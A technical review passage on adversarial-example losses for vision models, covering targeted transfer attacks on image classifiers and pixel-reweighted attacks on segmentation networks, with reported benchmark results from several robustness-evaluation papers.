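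An attacker without access to a model can make an adversarial example on another model, the surrogate, and hope that it transfers. Crossing the surrogate's decision boundary is not enough, because the attacked model's boundary lies elsewhere and an image just past the first may be well short of the second. Increasing the target class's lead over the other classes on the surrogate makes transfer more likely but does not guarantee it. A robustness test doesn't need this lead, because it only has to establish that the model under attack makes an error.

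Carlini and Wagner had already allowed for this with a setting, κ, that moves the cut-off from zero to −κ, so the search continues until the target leads by κ. They left κ at zero when looking for the smallest change and recommended high-confidence examples for testing whether a defence prevents transfer.

Cross-entropy is poorly suited to widening the target logit's lead over the other logits, because its gradient shrinks once the model confidently predicts the target. *Logit Margin Matters* tracked the logits of 50 images during a targeted cross-entropy attack on a ResNet-50. The target's lead grew quickly at first and then levelled off.

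Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, proposed maximising the target's logit alone, so that its weight in the gradient stays at 1 however confident the model becomes. They also found that researchers had underestimated targeted transfer because they usually stopped their attacks after only a few steps. According to *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023), even the conventional sign-step attack transfers well if it runs for long enough and is combined with simple techniques for improving transfer.

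*Logit Margin Matters* compared these losses on 1,000 ImageNet-style images with a perturbation budget of 16/255. All the attacks used momentum, random resizing and padding, and gradient smoothing across neighbouring pixels, which are commonly used to improve transfer. The table gives the percentage of adversarial images made on ResNet-50 that DenseNet-121 classified as the target class.

| Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
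|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 27.0 | 40.2 | 42.7 |
| Target's logit | 31.4 | 64.0 | 71.8 |
| Cross-entropy, logits divided by 5 | 33.3 | 69.9 | 77.8 |
| Cross-entropy, logits divided by the gap between the top two | 33.3 | 65.8 | 76.5 |

Using the target's logit as the loss beats plain cross-entropy by 4.4 points after 20 steps and by 29.1 after 300, so a short test would have missed most of the difference. The last row uses the same rescaling as MIFPE, which was designed to find more errors in a single model.

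### Why a higher temperature helps

Dividing the logits by 5 is the same as setting the softmax temperature to 5. After 300 steps, the transfer rate to DenseNet-121 was 19.5% at a temperature of 0.5, 42.7% at 1, 67.7% at 2 and 77.8% at 5. It then fell slowly to 72.3% at 100, almost the same as the rate with the target's logit as the loss.

At a very high temperature, cross-entropy pushes the target logit up and all the other logits down about equally. In these networks, each logit is a weighted sum of the same internal features, and the weights of all the classes add up to nearly zero, so the equal downward pushes almost cancel. This leaves mainly the push on the target, which is why the two losses converge. The best results came from a temperature at which cross-entropy still pushes the target's closest rivals down harder than the other classes.

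*Logit Margin Matters* attributes cross-entropy's poor transfer to its vanishing gradient. This explanation is incomplete, because the attack takes sign steps, which ignore the gradient's size, and the levelling-off begins at a lead of around 10, too small to cause serious rounding errors. The gradient's direction may matter more, because once the target is ahead, ordinary cross-entropy puts nearly all its effort into lowering the few classes closest behind, and these may not be the target's closest rivals on another model.

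Momentum could also make the gradient's size matter again. The attack adds each new gradient to a running total and steps in the direction given by the total's sign. If the code doesn't scale the gradients to a common size, the large early ones outweigh the tiny later ones and the attack keeps stepping in its early directions. Rerunning the comparison with every gradient scaled to the same length would separate the two explanations.

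### How far the transfer results extend

Using the target's logit as the loss has the largest advantage over cross-entropy when the target class is implausible. *Logit Margin Matters* varied the target from the class ranked second on the original image to the one ranked last, again transferring attacks from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121. With the second-ranked class as the target, the success rate was 77.4% for cross-entropy and 83.7% for the target's logit. With the last-ranked class, cross-entropy fell to 7.0% and the target's logit to 52.4%. For that class, dividing the logits by a temperature of 10 before computing cross-entropy raised its success rate to 62.5%, while dividing them by the gap between the top two logits raised it to 23.0%.

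The surrogate matters as much as the loss. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, 0.3% of the images fooled DenseNet-121 when the loss was cross-entropy and 13.9% when it was the target's logit. With Inception-v3, no loss in the main comparison got above 4% on any of the other networks. The best temperature was also higher for VGG-16 than for ResNet-50. *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024), a follow-up by the same group, normalises the logits to avoid choosing a temperature for each surrogate, and reports better transfer than with the target's logit.

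Zhang and colleagues give the clearest example of a loss that does better on the surrogate but worse on another model. They compared cross-entropy with their relative cross-entropy, which treats all non-target classes equally. With 200 steps and the same techniques for improving transfer, cross-entropy reached the target class on 100% of images on the ResNet-50 surrogate but only 38.2% on DenseNet-121, while relative cross-entropy reached it on 98.9% and 70.2%. Without those techniques, the transfer rates were 0.5% for cross-entropy and 3.9% for relative cross-entropy, so the choice of loss made a large difference only in combination with them.

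The choice of loss hardly mattered for untargeted transfer. With the aids and 20 steps, examples made on ResNet-50 fooled DenseNet-121 98.1% of the time with the logit margin, 99.3% with cross-entropy and 99.2% with relative cross-entropy. An untargeted attack succeeds whichever of the 999 wrong classes the second model predicts.

Targeted attacks succeeded much less often against a commercial system. *Logit Margin Matters* used four networks together as surrogates and submitted 100 images to Google Cloud Vision. The attack succeeded on 16 images with the target's logit as the loss, 15 with cross-entropy at a temperature of 5, and 12 with the gap-based rescaling. With so few images, none of these differences is meaningful.

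## Attacks on image segmentation

A segmentation model assigns a class, such as road, car or sky, to each pixel of an image rather than to the image as a whole. It computes separate logits for each pixel, usually from a wide area around it, so changing the brightness of one pixel can affect the labels of many. The attacker tries to make as many labels wrong as possible, within the usual limit on the change to each pixel. A full-size image from Cityscapes, a standard dataset of street scenes, has about two million pixels to label.

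Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels that the model labels correctly. Intersection over union for a class is the number of pixels the model correctly assigns to that class, divided by the number that have it in the true labels, the model's labels or both. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) averages this score over the classes, which gives rare and common classes equal weight. Lower pixel accuracy or mIoU means a stronger attack.

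### Why gradient size matters again

In segmentation, the attack loss is a sum of losses, one for each labelled pixel. PGD adds up their gradients and takes the sign of the total. Multiplying a classifier's loss by a positive number doesn't change the sign step, but multiplying one pixel's loss changes its weight in the sum, which can reverse the step.

Suppose a model with two classes labels pixel A correctly, giving the true class a probability of 0.9, and labels pixel B wrongly, giving the true class a probability of 0.05. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the true class's logit has size 1 − p_y, which is 0.1 for A and 0.95 for B. Suppose also that brightening one spot lowers the true class's logit lead by 1 at A and raises it by 1 at B. The total gradient is then 0.1 − 0.95 = −0.85, so the attack darkens the spot. This makes A harder to misclassify and gains nothing at B,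 which was already misclassified. Brightening the spot until both leads had moved by 2.5 would have left both pixels misclassified.

*Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) shows that this also holds with more than two classes. With K classes, the squared norm of the cross-entropy gradient with respect to the logits lies between (1 − p_y)² · K/(K − 1) and (1 − p_y)² + (1 − p_y). Both bounds rise as p_y falls, so the most confidently misclassified pixels have the most influence.

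### Four ways to reweight the pixels

Researchers have mostly kept cross-entropy and multiplied its gradient at each pixel by some factor.

*SegPGD* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) weights the loss by 1 − λ for correct pixels and λ for wrong ones. At step t of T, λ is (t − 1)/(2T), so the attack starts by ignoring the wrong pixels and ends by weighting both groups almost equally. Gu and colleagues raise λ because pixels that the attack ignores can become correct again. In the two-pixel example, B outweighs A from the 21st of 100 steps. On a PSPNet (a common segmentation network) trained with three-step PGD attacks, 100 steps of SegPGD reduced mIoU on PASCAL VOC images to 9.67%, compared with 13.89% for ordinary PGD.

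*CosPGD* (Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper, 2023) argues that SegPGD's factor makes the gradient unstable because it jumps when a pixel switches between correct and incorrect classification. CosPGD's factor is the cosine similarity between the pixel's probabilities and a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, which equals p_y divided by the length of the probability vector. It falls smoothly as the true class loses probability. On DeepLabV3, another standard network, mIoU after 100 steps was 6.79% with PGD, 2.69% with SegPGD and almost 0% with CosPGD.

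The published CosPGD formula differentiates the product of this factor and cross-entropy, which adds a second term to the gradient. With two classes, the product is highest when p_y is about 0.41. Following the formula literally would therefore pull a pixel with a p_y below this value back towards the decision boundary. Treating the factor as a constant avoids this.

Croce and colleagues' masked cross-entropy excludes pixels that are already misclassified. The masked loss jumps whenever a pixel switches between correct and incorrect classification, which would disrupt APGD's choice of step size, so they apply the mask only to the gradient. A balanced version also divides each pixel's loss by the number of training pixels in its true class. This targets mIoU, because a class's intersection over union cannot exceed the share of its pixels that the model labels correctly.

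Their other loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's probabilities and the true label. This divergence never exceeds log 2, and its gradient is cross-entropy's gradient times ½ · p_y · log((1 + p_y)/p_y), a factor that goes to zero with p_y. The vanishing gradient is a drawback in training, as it is for the probability margin, and Croce and colleagues found no benefit from training on their attack losses.

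The table gives the size of each pixel's weight on the true class's logit in the example, with CosPGD's factor held constant.

| Loss | Pixel A (correct) | Pixel B (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.100 | 0.950 |
| SegPGD, first step | 0.100 | 0 |
| SegPGD, halfway | 0.075 | 0.238 |
| CosPGD | 0.099 | 0.050 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0.100 | 0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.034 | 0.072 |

The Jensen–Shannon attack still darkens the spot. It would brighten the spot if B's true class had a probability of 0.01, because B's weight would then be 0.023.

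### The Tsallis loss

Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, replace these separate formulas with one family of losses, governed by a number q:

L_q = (1 − p_y^(1−q)) / (1 − q)

Its derivative with respect to p_y is −p_y^(−q). Cross-entropy's derivative is −1/p_y, so the Tsallis derivative is p_y^(1−q) times as large. Both losses depend on the logits only through p_y, and the same factor therefore carries over to the whole gradient:

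∇L_q = p_y^(1−q) · ∇CE

As q approaches 1, the factor approaches 1 and the loss becomes cross-entropy. At q = 0 the loss is 1 − p_y, which has the same gradient as −p_y, the true-class term of the probability margin.

The weight on the true class's logit has size p_y^(1−q) · (1 − p_y). For q below 1, setting its derivative to zero gives (1 − q)(1 − p_y) = p_y, so the weight is largest at

p_y = (1 − q)/(2 − q)

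Lowering q moves the peak towards pixels that the model labels correctly and confidently.

| q | Factor | Probability at the peak | Weight at A | Weight at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (cross-entropy) | 1 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.950 |
| 0.5 | √p_y | 0.33 | 0.095 | 0.212 |
| 0 | p_y | 0.50 | 0.090 | 0.048 |
| −1 | p_y² | 0.67 | 0.081 | 0.002 |
| −2 | p_y³ | 0.75 | 0.073 | 0.0001 |

TsallisPGD raises q steadily from −2 to 1 during the attack, so it concentrates first on high-confidence pixels and finishes with ordinary cross-entropy. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026) proposes the opposite order, starting with correctly classified, low-confidence pixels and spreading to more stable ones.

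### Results with the same optimiser

Matyasko and colleagues compared six losses on seven models, each with three perturbation budgets. The images came from Cityscapes, PASCAL VOC and ADE20K, which has 150 classes. Two models were undefended, two used an early defence, DDC-AT, and Croce and colleagues had adversarially trained the other three. Every attack ran 300 steps of APGD from one random start. Each began with twice the allowed budget and reduced it in stages, a method that Croce and colleagues had introduced to stop the search from getting stuck.

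The table shows pixel accuracy and mIoU after the attack, in per cent. The last row averages all 21 combinations of model and budget.

| Model and budget | Cross-entropy | Masked | SegPGD | Jensen–Shannon | CosPGD | TsallisPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, DDC-AT, 0.5/255 | 42.2 / 20.0 | 26.2 / 13.9 | 36.2 / 18.3 | 29.2 / 14.3 | 27.1 / 14.0 | 27.3 / 14.1 |
| VOC, UPerNet, 4/255 | 89.0 / 65.5 | 89.2 / 65.8 | 88.7 / 64.7 | 88.7 / 64.8 | 88.8 / 65.0 | 88.7 / 64.7 |
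| VOC, UPerNet, 8/255 | 77.2 / 45.8 | 73.8 / 40.4 | 73.0 / 39.1 | 74.0 / 41.5 | 73.1 / 40.1 | 72.8 / 39.0 |
| VOC, UPerNet, 12/255 | 53.1 / 23.2 | 31.5 / 10.1 | 35.9 / 11.6 | 38.4 / 15.2 | 34.6 / 12.6 | 30.7 / 9.7 |
| ADE20K, Segmenter, 8/255 | 39.8 / 9.4 | 36.0 / 8.5 | 34.3 / 7.5 | 34.4 / 7.7 | 34.0 / 7.6 | 34.0 / 7.6 |
| Average of all 21 | 39.5 / 17.9 | 29.5 / 13.6 | 32.2 / 14.5 | 31.0 / 14.3 | 29.8 / 13.7 | 29.2 / 13.3 |

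TsallisPGD was best or joint best in 16 of the 21 combinations on accuracy and in 13 on mIoU. It led masked cross-entropy by an average of only 0.3 points on each measure, but led plain cross-entropy by about ten points on accuracy. Reducing the influence of misclassified pixels therefore matters much more than the exact formula used to do it.

The shared optimiser also changes the ranking from the earlier paper. Croce and colleagues had run SegPGD and CosPGD with plain PGD, but had run their own losses with APGD and the shrinking budget. On the VOC UPerNet at 12/255, accuracy was 45.3% with SegPGD, 56.6% with CosPGD and 38.6% with Jensen–Shannon. When Matyasko and colleagues gave all three the same optimiser, both older attacks beat Jensen–Shannon, so much of the original gap evidently came from the optimiser rather than the loss.

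Masked cross-entropy does worst at small budgets. On the VOC UPerNet, it was slightly weaker than plain cross-entropy at 4/255 but more than 21 points stronger at 12/255. Croce and colleagues suggest that a small budget leaves many wrong pixels close to the decision boundary, where they easily become correct again if the attack ignores them. With a large budget, most wrong pixels are too far past the boundary for this to happen.

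The tests with a fixed q fit that account. On both the VOC UPerNet and the ADE20K Segmenter, accuracy was lowest with q = 0.5 at 4/255, q = 0 at 8/255 and q = −1 at 12/255. On the Cityscapes DDC-AT model, it was lowest with q = −2 at the smallest budget and q = −1 at the other two. No fixed value was best for every model and budget, so Matyasko and colleagues chose a schedule. They picked it from six candidates on separate validation images and then used it unchanged.

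The schedule's main benefit is that a tester does not have to choose q. On these three models, it lowered accuracy by at most 0.8 points more than the best fixed value for each budget. This gain is small, since accuracy under plain cross-entropy differs by up to 1.6 points between the two sets of results. Running several fixed values of q and keeping the best result for each image worked better than the schedule. On the VOC UPerNet at 12/255, it reduced accuracy to 27.2%, compared with 30.7% for the schedule.

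The comparison also leaves out balanced masked cross-entropy, the loss designed for mIoU. Croce and colleagues had tested it on the three models they trained, with the same number of steps and optimiser. The balanced loss gave a lower mIoU than TsallisPGD in seven of nine combinations of model and budget. On the VOC UPerNet at 12/255, mIoU was 6.7% with the balanced loss and 9.7% with TsallisPGD. Accuracy was higher with the balanced loss, at 36.9% against 30.7%, so the better attack depends on which measure the tester wants to reduce.

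Plain cross-entropy can outperform more specialised losses when it is used with a different optimiser. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, ran ten attacks on each of their models and found that none was always best. On a Cityscapes DeepLabV3 model trained entirely on SegPGD examples, cross-entropy with the Adam optimiser reduced mIoU to 23.11%, while four APGD attacks with losses designed for segmentation reduced it to between 25.14% and 28.41%.

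Halmosi and colleagues calculated mIoU for each image and averaged the results, which gives small objects more influence than the usual calculation over the whole test set. This choice can change the conclusion about whether a defence works. Under all ten attacks together, one of Croce and colleagues' VOC models had an mIoU of 32.79% by the usual calculation and 13.20% by the per-image one. The attacks had often erased small objects while leaving much of the large ones intact.

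### Would a margin work better?

None of these studies tests the full logit margin or probability margin against cross-entropy with the same optimiser and budget, though some segmentation attacks use related losses. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) describes Dense Adversary Generation, which raises the logit of a randomly chosen wrong class and lowers the true class's logit at every pixel that is still classified correctly. The attack reduced the mIoU of one undefended network from 65.49% to 4.09%, but the paper does not compare its loss with others.

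*Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation* (Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed, 2022) introduces ALMA prox, which looks for the smallest change that makes 99% of the labels wrong and uses the DLR to check each pixel. Croce and colleagues tested it on 160 VOC images with one of their defended models. At a budget of 32/255, ALMA prox failed to reach the 99% target on 77% of the images, while APGD with masked cross-entropy reached it on all of them. This result provides little evidence about the losses because the two attacks search in such different ways.

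Judging by the formulas, an attacker using the logit margin would probably need a mask. This loss gives the true class's logit a weight of −1 at every pixel, however confident the model is. In the two-pixel example, A and B would cancel exactly, which is better than letting B dominate. But as the attack succeeds, misclassified pixels outnumber correctly classified ones and receive most of the total weight.

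With two classes, the probability margin's gradient is twice that of the Tsallis loss at q = 0, so the two attacks would take the same sign steps. With more classes, the margin has an extra term that raises the top wrong class's probability. On the three models used to test fixed values of q, q = 0 gave a lower accuracy than cross-entropy at every budget, by 8.3 points on average, which is encouraging for the part the two losses share.

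However, the extra term could waste effort. Suppose the true class at a pixel has a probability of 0.01 and two wrong classes have 0.50 and 0.49. The Tsallis loss at q = 0 gives this pixel no weight larger than 0.01. The probability margin puts a weight of about 0.26 on the leading wrong class, which only widens its lead over the other wrong class. Such pixels are probably more common with ADE20K's 150 classes than with Cityscapes' 19, and a mask would prevent this waste.

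A masked margin might still improve on the existing attacks. SegPGD, masked cross-entropy, Jensen–Shannon and Tsallis change each pixel's weight, but within a pixel they divide the upward push among the wrong classes exactly as cross-entropy does. A margin would concentrate that push on the leading wrong class, and doing so usually helped on CIFAR classifiers.
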